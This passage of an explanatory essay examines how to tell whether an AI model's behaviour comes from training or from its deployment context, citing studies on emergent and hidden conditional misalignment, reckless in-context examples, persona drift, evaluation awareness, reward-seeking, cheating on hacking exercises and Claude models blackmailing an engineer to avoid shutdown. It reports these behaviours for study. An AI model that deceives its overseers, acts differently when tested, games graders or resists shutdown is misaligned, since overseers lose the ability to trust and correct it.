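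The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. At some point between 336 and 630 billion pieces of text, the word "many" in the question began to affect its answers more than the misleading example did. Its accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion pieces, and it could not reliably write the answer without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion. So a model can begin to use the relevant information long before its answers improve.

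### Bad advice in training and in the context

Labels and word endings are fairly simple cases. It is less clear how to interpret cases where a few bad examples seem to change a model's whole manner.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning is further training on a small specialised set of examples, and according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this set contained 6,000. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. Nikita Afonin and colleagues later showed that bad examples in the context can produce something similar without any change to the weights.

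Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied how fine-tuning can hide misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled a hundred answers to each. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and less than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when they told the models in a system prompt to write their answers inside a Python template, the shares rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

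An elimination test would give a misleading result here too. The misbehaviour comes from the fine-tuning, and the system prompt asks only for a format. But the model misbehaves often with the prompt and rarely without it, so an investigator might well blame whoever wrote the prompt. The developer may also have made the misbehaviour harder to find by adding good examples. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes were poisonous. One of these models gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a message from someone bored on a fishing trip, and never when the same message was about a road trip.

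Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested the in-context version. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either investments or extreme sports, followed by an unrelated question. The same advice appeared in one condition as examples of how the assistant answers users and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult. A second model scored the answers, and people checked a sample.

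On 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, medicine or crime, the examples led to misaligned answers far more often than the documents did:

| Advice in the context | Shown as examples | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Given the advice as examples, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. Given it as documents, Gemini suggested learning the language gradually and building a community. Grok 4.1 and, more weakly, Kimi K2.5 also gave worse answers after some examples, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect.

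There is evidence both that the examples taught Gemini to be reckless and that they set off a recklessness it already had. The eight examples were about investments or sports, not loneliness, so the content of Gemini's reckless advice to a lonely person must have come largely from training. Liu and colleagues also found that a description of a reckless character could replace the examples, which suggests that Gemini could already play such a character and the prompt only had to specify which one. But the examples also showed which way to answer, and without them or an equivalent description, nothing in the prompt would have called for recklessness. The context therefore set the general direction of the behaviour, and training supplied the details.

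The same question arises about fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a pattern of internal activity associated with misbehaviour was present before the model was trained on any bad examples. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned this way raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. So fine-tuning, even though it changes the weights, may have worked partly by strengthening something from earlier training. The misbehaviour still counts here as training-instilled, because both stages of training came before deployment.

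### Similar answers from different routes

An investigator who saw only the reckless answer to the lonely person could not tell whether it came from fine-tuning or from eight examples in the prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a difference between the two cases in the pattern of answers across many questions.

They made four models misbehave in three ways: by fine-tuning them on insecure code, by telling them in a system prompt to be evil, and by showing them eight evil answers. These answers were broadly evil, unlike the narrow advice that Liu and colleagues used. Another model then scored how evil the four models' answers to 2,000 everyday requests were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured how close each request was to the insecure-code training data by comparing the internal activity that the two produced in the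 original model.

| How the model came to misbehave | Average evilness | Correlation of evilness with distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.745 |
| System prompt | 49.9 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.429 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that evilness always fell as a request got further from the training data. The correlation was fairly close to −1 for the fine-tuned models but not, on average, for the other models. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil character, contrary to the idea of a ready-made persona.

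This comparison is useful but somewhat unfair to the other routes, because all the distances are measured from the insecure code, which the other models had never seen. There was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on it. A fairer test would also measure each request's distance from the eight evil examples. The averages hide differences between models too. Olmo 3.1 had a correlation of −0.645 after fine-tuning and −0.663 with the evil prompt, so the pattern would not have shown which route produced its behaviour.

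### When training and context are each enough

A behaviour that persists can mislead, as can one that disappears. The model may have learned the persistent behaviour from the context even though training alone would have produced it.

Suppose a saved note tells an assistant to give distances in kilometres, and training has already given it the same habit. When an investigator deletes the note, the assistant still uses kilometres. This shows that it doesn't need the note, but the deployed copy may still have been following it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and either would have been enough. If both causes were instructions, the investigator could remove both, but one is in the weights, and deleting those would leave no model to test.

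The film reviews are a real example. When the labels in the prompt are correct, a large model can succeed by learning from the examples or by relying on what it already knows. Without the examples, a capable model asked for "positive" or "negative" will still label most reviews correctly. But when Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, the large model mostly followed them, so success without the examples doesn't show that they had no influence.

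So it is often better to change a suspected source than to delete it. If the investigator changes the requested unit in the note to miles and the assistant switches to miles, then the assistant can take its units from the note. The switch is evidence, but not proof, that it was doing so before the edit. An assistant might rely on habit while the note matches that habit, and follow the note only when the two conflict.

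Overdetermination also affects how the developer can fix the behaviour. If the developer wants miles, deleting the note or retraining the model won't be enough on its own, because the other cause will remain. The developer has to do both, or write a new note that the model reliably follows.

### Tests that distinguish teaching from setting off

An investigator can use the context to present arbitrary material that training could not have supplied. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with invented languages. One consisted of strings of digits generated by nested rules, in which a symbol might expand into "9 8 7" or "8 7". They gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. A model passed if it assigned higher probabilities to new strings that obeyed the rules than to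 similar strings that broke them. Anything a model had learned about this particular language must have come from the strings in its prompt or fine-tuning data.

Fine-tuning generally worked better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. When a model had seen few examples and only partly learned a language, both methods tended to favour the same strings. The strings they favoured diverged as the number of examples grew. Two copies of a model may therefore behave alike early on even if they learned in different ways.

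Even arbitrary symbols are not completely neutral. How well the models learned from the prompt depended on which symbols the language used. Pan and colleagues had noticed that models tended to associate "0" with negative reviews, so for each prompt they chose again which number stood for which label.

The same idea applies to the coding agent that falsely reports having run tests. Suppose the project's past notes are full of unverified claims that "all tests pass". The investigator could change the wording to something odd, such as "suite clear, grade seven". If the agent begins to use that phrase in its reports, it must have taken the wording from the notes. It may still have a trained tendency to make false claims, which the investigator would have to check for in a project without such notes.

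A second test is to vary the number of examples. A model learning a pairing should do better with more examples, as large models did with Pan and colleagues' arbitrary labels. A model that only needs to recognise the task should stop improving once it has recognised it, as happened with random labels. This test is suggestive at best. Gemini's response to reckless investment advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model began to refuse. Even a steady increase does not prove that the context taught the behaviour, because misbehaviour also rose steadily when researchers added more of the internal pattern described earlier, which gave the model nothing to learn from.

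The most useful test is probably to change the content of the context while keeping its form. Liu and colleagues replaced the reckless documents with sensible ones of nearly the same length and kept an instruction to continue in the same manner. The share of misaligned answers fell from 54.3% to zero, so the instruction and layout alone could not have caused the misalignment.

But this result does not settle whether the documents taught the recklessness. Gemini gives sensible answers by default, so we would also see them if the reckless text were only a trigger and the researchers had removed it. A test shows teaching only if the behaviour changes to match new content that calls for something the model would not otherwise do. Reversed labels meet this condition, since a model that has learned from them gives reversed answers. So does *wug-or-nak*, because the answer changes whenever the prompt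 assigns a different ending to "many".

When the context only triggers a behaviour, changing the content of the context usually stops the behaviour or leaves it unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues found that when training prompts had explicitly allowed bad behaviour, later prompts with a similar form could set it off even if they meant the opposite. A model that followed the meaning of those later prompts would have behaved well.

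### The trained ability to learn

One could object that nothing a model learns in context is independent of training, because training gave it the ability to learn. The evidence for this is good. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with made-up words, a model with 1.7 billion weights at first had a strong tendency to copy the nearest example. The researchers continued its training on text in which 3% of the material was invented documents that defined endings and then asked about them. Within 50 million pieces of text the model had almost stopped copying, and by the end it could write the correct form nearly every time. The improvement came from practice at using definitions, since ordinary passages that defined terms and later used them had no such effect.

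Lorenz's inherited teacher raises the same issue, because he traced even what a chick learns in the egg back to the genome. By the same reasoning, we would have to say that *wug-or-nak*, and everything else a language model picks up in use, was instilled by training. But training gave the model only its ability to combine endings. The prompt supplied *-or* and *-nak*, and different endings would have produced a different word.

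Lorenz was right, though, that a teacher affects what is learned. Liu and colleagues put reckless advice either in the assistant's own earlier messages or in a software tool's output, and asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini followed both about equally. After investment advice, Grok followed its own apparent messages in 35.2% of answers but the tool's output in fewer than 2%. Both models saw the same advice, so the difference between them presumably comes from how their developers trained them. In further tests that also asked the model to continue reckless advice, between 40% and 56% of answers were misaligned. Adding a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence, while leaving the advice in the context, reduced this to 0 of 105 answers in every test.

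## Why a test cannot remove the whole environment

An investigator can delete an agent's instructions, memory and documents but still has to give it a task in some form. An investigator who concludes that a surviving habit came from training also assumes a complete list of deployment factors and a neutral baseline, both of which are hard to obtain.

### An empty prompt is still a prompt

A language model works by continuing text, so it produces nothing until it is given some. In a chatbot, this text has a fixed format, with markers that show where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply should begin. Developers use such a format in the later stages of training. Deleting the system prompt leaves the markers in place, so even when a user types a single word, the model is continuing a dialogue that includes an assistant.

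Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined the role that models take when nobody assigns them one. They had three open models answer questions as 275 different characters and recorded the models' internal activity. For comparison, the models answered the same questions with no system prompt or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself". In the recorded activity, the characters differed mainly along a scale from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default answers lay almost at the professional end. A model without instructions therefore already has the role of a helpful assistant.

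The role a model plays has a large effect on what a test measures. When Lu and colleagues asked the three models harmful questions with no role prompt, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When a system prompt first cast the model as a character likely to comply, between 65.3% and 88.5% were. The high rates are not surprising, because these role prompts came from a collection designed to defeat safeguards. But an investigator who wanted to know whether a willingness to help with crimes was "in the weights" would get nearly opposite answers from the two settings. The low rate is the rate for the helpful assistant, which is what a developer about to release one needs to know, but the shorter prompt doesn't make it more accurate.

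Less dramatic changes matter too. A request to answer inside a Python template brought out the misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues had trained into GPT-4o. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. Increasingly strict warnings against cheating cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. An investigator therefore can't subtract one general effect of such warnings from every model's results.

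### Character in long conversations

The start of a conversation is a setting too, and models may behave differently later on.

Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model's internal activity stayed close to that of the default assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, which a test of single questions would probably have missed. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to its default role. Much of this drift may therefore be a response to what people say late in such conversations, and length alone may matter less.

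Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift in coding as well. They collected 57 long working sessions from volunteers and used one of them, with 1,242 turns, to compare 23 models. At up to 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but name Python and explain why after hours of debugging. The researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the assistant's usual manner. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

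The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Unrelated sessions and the same session in shuffled order had a comparable effect, so the models were probably responding to real working sessions in general rather than to anything specific to this one. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding, but they tracked internal activity during short conversations without tools, while Ding and colleagues scored answers to personal questions after long sessions with tools.

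*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as a conversation went on and eventually returned to their default manner. One suggested explanation is that the system prompt becomes an ever smaller part of the context. If so, deleting the operator's prompt could change an agent's behaviour a great deal at the fifth turn but hardly at all at the five-hundredth.

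A habit that disappears in a new conversation may depend only on the length of the earlier conversation, not on what was said in it. Replacing the history with an unrelated conversation of the same length, as Jain and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than deleting it.

### When a stripped setting looks like a test

An agent with no user, no history and a single tidy task is in a setting more like an exam than a job. If the agent recognises this, it may behave differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

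In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. They reported the results as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The best overall score was 0.83, and the best on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

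*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of three companies' model families. The wording of the question mattered a lot. On transcripts from two tests of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but usually did when asked about the interaction's origin.

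These experiments measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, and did not study whether models act on what they notice. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would.

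How much a model's behaviour changes when it is told about a test may also be changing from one model to the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's models in an environment that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment, chosen because it seemed the most revealing. The new model may also have taken the line as a hint to behave well, which is slightly different from behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

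Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing:

- According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.
- For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%.
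- The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

These percentages come from different methods, so they can't show which company's models are more aware. They also don't show how much awareness improved or worsened the models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card, which gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

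Evaluation awareness could mislead the investigator in either direction. Suppose the coding agent stops making false claims once the investigator removes its memory. The investigator may conclude that the memory caused the claims, when the agent was being careful because an empty memory suggested a test. Or a model may behave worse in a bare setting because nothing there appears to have real consequences. The investigator can't remove "looks like a test" as a separate factor, because whether a setting looks like a test depends on all the other factors, including which ones are missing.

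### Two factors that each seem to explain everything

Even if the investigator could list and remove every factor, it might not be possible to assign each one a separate share of the results. In the invented example of the coding agent, suppose the agent with the operator's prompt but no memory makes 6 false claims in 100 tasks instead of 28, and the other three results stay the same.

| | With the operator's prompt | Without the operator's prompt |
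|---|---|---|
| With memory | 30 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Without memory | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Removing either the memory or the prompt alone now prevents 24 false claims, and removing both prevents only 25. Each factor seems to account for 96% of the effect, so the two shares add up to 192%.

A pattern like this could arise if the prompt included an instruction to write reports in the format saved in the agent's memory, and that format included the line "Tests run: yes". The agent would ignore the format without the prompt, and would have no format to follow without the memory. Five false claims occur with neither factor, either factor alone adds one more, and the remaining 23 appear only when both are present. This is called an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the other.

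An investigator who started with the bare agent and added one factor at a time would reach the opposite conclusion, that neither the memory nor the prompt matters. Adding either one alone would raise the count only from 5 to 6.

Senchuk quotes the psychologist Kurt Koffka, who compared behaviour to the current in an electrical circuit. The current is proportional to both the driving force and the conductivity of the system, so Koffka thought it unreasonable to ask how much of the current is due to each. Ten volts across a wire with a conductance of 3 siemens produce 30 amperes, and removing either the voltage or the wire stops the current. Koffka concluded that people inherit no fixed set of reactions, only internal conditions that determine behaviour together with external ones.

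Weights and context are related in a similar way. An agent needs both to act, so its dishonesty can't be divided into a percentage due to weights and a percentage due to context. We can still ask what difference a particular change would make. Raising the voltage from 10 to 12 volts adds 6 amperes, and deleting the operator's prompt prevents 24 false claims, at least while the memory is present.

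That last condition also limits what biologists can learn from heritability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures the share of variation in a population that goes along with genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading a heritability of 0.49 for schizophrenia as meaning that the disorder is 49% innate. In a population of clones, every trait would have a heritability of zero because there are no genetic differences. Giving all children equal access to education would raise the heritability of IQ by removing some environmental differences. When genes and environment interact, a heritability measured in one population may not apply to another.

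All copies of a released model are clones in this sense. They have the same weights, so differences between their answers have other causes, though the weights affect everything they do. The measured effect of a deployment factor is also not a fixed property of that factor, because it depends on the population. If 90% of the coding agent's customers turn its memory on, the operator's prompt adds an average of 21.7 false claims per 100 tasks, but if only 10% do, it adds 3.3.

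### What an outside tester cannot see

Someone who tests a model through its provider may not know which model produced an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, but a test of risky behaviour might well concentrate on those topics. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who did not search the logs could have attributed Opus's habits to Fable's weights. Testers who connected through the API received a refusal unless they had chosen the older model as a substitute.

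Starting a new conversation may not remove the effects of earlier ones either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. A safety researcher who sends hundreds of dangerous requests could plausibly be flagged, and later tests would then measure a more cautious model than earlier ones did. Clearing the conversation would not undo this, because the information is stored in the provider's systems.

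Changing a model without changing its name also affects published comparisons. The same card compares Astra with earlier models and notes that the earlier models' scores may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. Public weights would avoid these problems, but the weights of the most capable commercial models are not public.

### Varying the environment instead of emptying it

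No setting is empty, so an investigator can test the behaviour in many different settings instead of looking for an empty one. The coding agent could work on old and new projects, in short and long sessions, with different roles and formats, and on tasks that look more or less like tests. If it makes false claims at about the same rate in all these settings, none of the features that varied is necessary for the habit. Varying several features at once can also reveal interactions between them.

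Records of real use are a good source of test settings. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Tasks like these contain clutter and odd requests that a test designer probably wouldn't invent.

Replayed records have a weakness, though, because another model usually wrote the assistant's side. In one method, researchers delete the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tried this and also replaced more of the conversation, up to the last nine messages. The identity of the original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. The new model might notice the unfamiliar style or imitate the earlier model's habits. Records of a model's own conversations would be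 better, but they don't exist before its release, and afterwards the provider holds most of them.

The conclusion should cover only the range tested. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in such a restricted claim instead of a score. For the coding agent, an investigator might report that false claims occurred in 4% to 7% of tasks across twelve kinds of project, three prompt formats and sessions of up to 500 turns. OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after releasing it, stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

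The embryologist Conrad Waddington used the term canalization for development that reaches the same result in many environments. He pictured a developing organism as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. In a deep valley, the ball reaches the same place despite moderate disturbances. The philosopher André Ariew proposed defining innateness this way, so that a trait is more innate if its development withstands variation in more features of the environment, and over a wider range. This makes innateness a matter of degree, and a researcher can investigate it without removing the whole environment.

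Ariew also saw that a trait can appear everywhere for two reasons. Its development may not depend on a certain condition, or it may require a condition that happens to be present everywhere. Male rats are an example of the second. Mother rats lick their sons more than their daughters, and this affects the growth of spinal nerves that the males later need for mating. Since mothers normally do this, male rats generally develop the ability to mate, but it still depends on the licking. Ariew would therefore not call it innate, though his critics find that conclusion odd.

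For a language model, the chat format could be a part of the environment that the test leaves in place, as the licking was. A habit that persists through a thousand varied conversations may still depend on the chat markers and assistant role they all share. An investigator with access to the weights can check this by giving the model plain text to continue, without the markers or the assistant role.

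In canalization, the disturbances occur while the organism, represented by Waddington's ball, is still developing. An elimination test begins after training is over, so it can show that a habit the model already has appears in many settings, but not that the model would have acquired the habit under different training.

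## Tracing a behaviour to its training by changing the training

If a habit persists in fresh copies of a model across many settings, the model probably did not learn it in deployment. But "it came from training" is still vague. Suppose the coding agent keeps claiming to have run tests that it never ran. It may have learned this in pretraining, from programmers who wrote "all tests pass" without checking. A later stage of training may have rewarded confident reports. The architecture may make long command logs hard to use. Chance may also have played a part, because the weights start as random numbers and different starting values might have led to a different habit.

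To separate these explanations, someone has to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want researchers to do this far more often. The title refers to film crews who leave their mistakes for the editors to correct. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but they object that researchers rarely ask why a model developed a behaviour, even though an explanation of a training process would apply to every model the process produces. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, compares such work to developmental psychology, which uses milestones in infants'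 language as evidence of how children learn to speak.

### Comparing checkpoints

The method that needs the fewest resources is to give the same test to checkpoints from different stages of training, which shows when a behaviour appeared. Such tests showed that Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 had acquired most of their flattery before preference training.

Comparing only two checkpoints can mislead, because models also lose things they have learned. *LensLapse* (2026) describes a browser tool for exploring Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. At step 8,000 of training, one small Pythia model ranked "oxygen" as the most likely next word after "Water is made of hydrogen and". By step 143,000 it no longer did. Performance can also get worse and then recover. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to",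 where the next word should be "Mary". Within the first 3,000 steps, the models did worse than chance and then recovered. In one of them, the average error on ordinary text was falling at the same time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its users want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

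To test whether the model was seeking reward, the researchers changed its beliefs about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward seeking. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

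They took four checkpoints from a single run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and European Union law. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew simply because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

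Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found none that adequately accounted for the results.

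Reward-seeking increased during reinforcement learning in the study, which is strong evidence that this stage was responsible, but there was no second run with a different grader for comparison. A further experiment came closer to such a comparison by testing the open model gpt-oss-120b against a version given extra training to cheat for reward. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

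### Data, design and chance

A developer who changes the training data and gets a different model needs to know how much models differ when the data stay the same. The developer can measure this by repeating the training with a different random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) varied both seed and architecture. They trained small transformers, the architecture most current language models use, and small models of two alternative architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They used six seeds for each architecture and saved 73 checkpoints of every model, 1,314 in all. For a given seed, all three architectures trained on the same passages at the same steps. The researchers then measured the probability that each checkpoint assigned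 to tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from the training text.

From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, these models' architecture and starting weights made little difference to which words they predicted. The probabilities from models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93 across seeds and architectures.

The models also went through the same stages in the same order. At first they mostly predicted common words, whatever the context. Then their predictions began to depend on the previous word, and eventually on longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in models with up to 12 billion weights, including models trained on a different collection of text. They suggest that the order comes largely from the task of predicting the next word. Even a behaviour that every model develops may therefore depend little on any particular text.

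These results are weak evidence about flattery or dishonesty. The 18 models were tiny, with at most 169 million weights, and the test covered ordinary words in ordinary sentences. Two models could perform very similarly on that test and still behave differently when a user disputes a correct answer. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that even broad findings can depend on the seed. Near the point where an ability first appears, chance can separate otherwise identical runs into groups that generalise differently. Trott describes studies of Pythia models that differ only in their seeds. The models' predictions converge early in training, then diverge, then slowly converge again, and larger models end up more alike than smaller ones. Chance may therefore matter less in large models, but few people can afford to train one several times to check.

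### Leaving data out

The closest counterpart to raising an animal in isolation is training a model from scratch without a chosen kind of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to see whether it would keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and the same architecture, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained for equally long.

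The obvious test for the missing knowledge, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, was flawed because a model could get 46% of them right by always choosing the longest option. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge.

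Lorenz warned that an isolated animal may fail a test because it lacks something other than the information in question. Similarly, the filter might have left the models unable to follow a biology text at all. Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues makes that unlikely. They had a model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they understood the subject well enough to use information they had not learned in training. Their correct answers are a clear case of content learned in deployment.

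Further training can also help distinguish knowledge a model never acquired from knowledge it has but does not show. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous topic. When they trained the models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models soon regained the suppressed knowledge, but the filtered models gained none. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when trained on it for up to 10,000 steps.

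Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same approach to study behaviour. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or rebel, and a model trained on this text might learn to predict such conduct from an AI assistant. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

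The models then answered 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve the AI's own goals, such as making its successor secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept situations like those in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would generalise.

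| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the true deprivation experiment, and its results suggest that ordinary writing about AI contributes to harmful choices. We cannot tell from them which writing is responsible, because the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, many of them neutral. Extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect. Documents about good behaviour had a much larger one, and only that effect extended to the other situations.

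Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. Their error bars come from rewording the questions, so they do not measure chance differences between training runs. A drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from 45% to 51% could be.

All four models then went through the same later training. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read extra good examples made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading those examples early may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. The effect of a set of documents can therefore depend on later training, so testing a model straight after pretraining may give the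 wrong idea of how they affect the finished assistant.

### Remedies and causes

A developer can improve a model by adding training data without finding out what was wrong with the original training, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail. Claude might have generalised badly from training aimed at other skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

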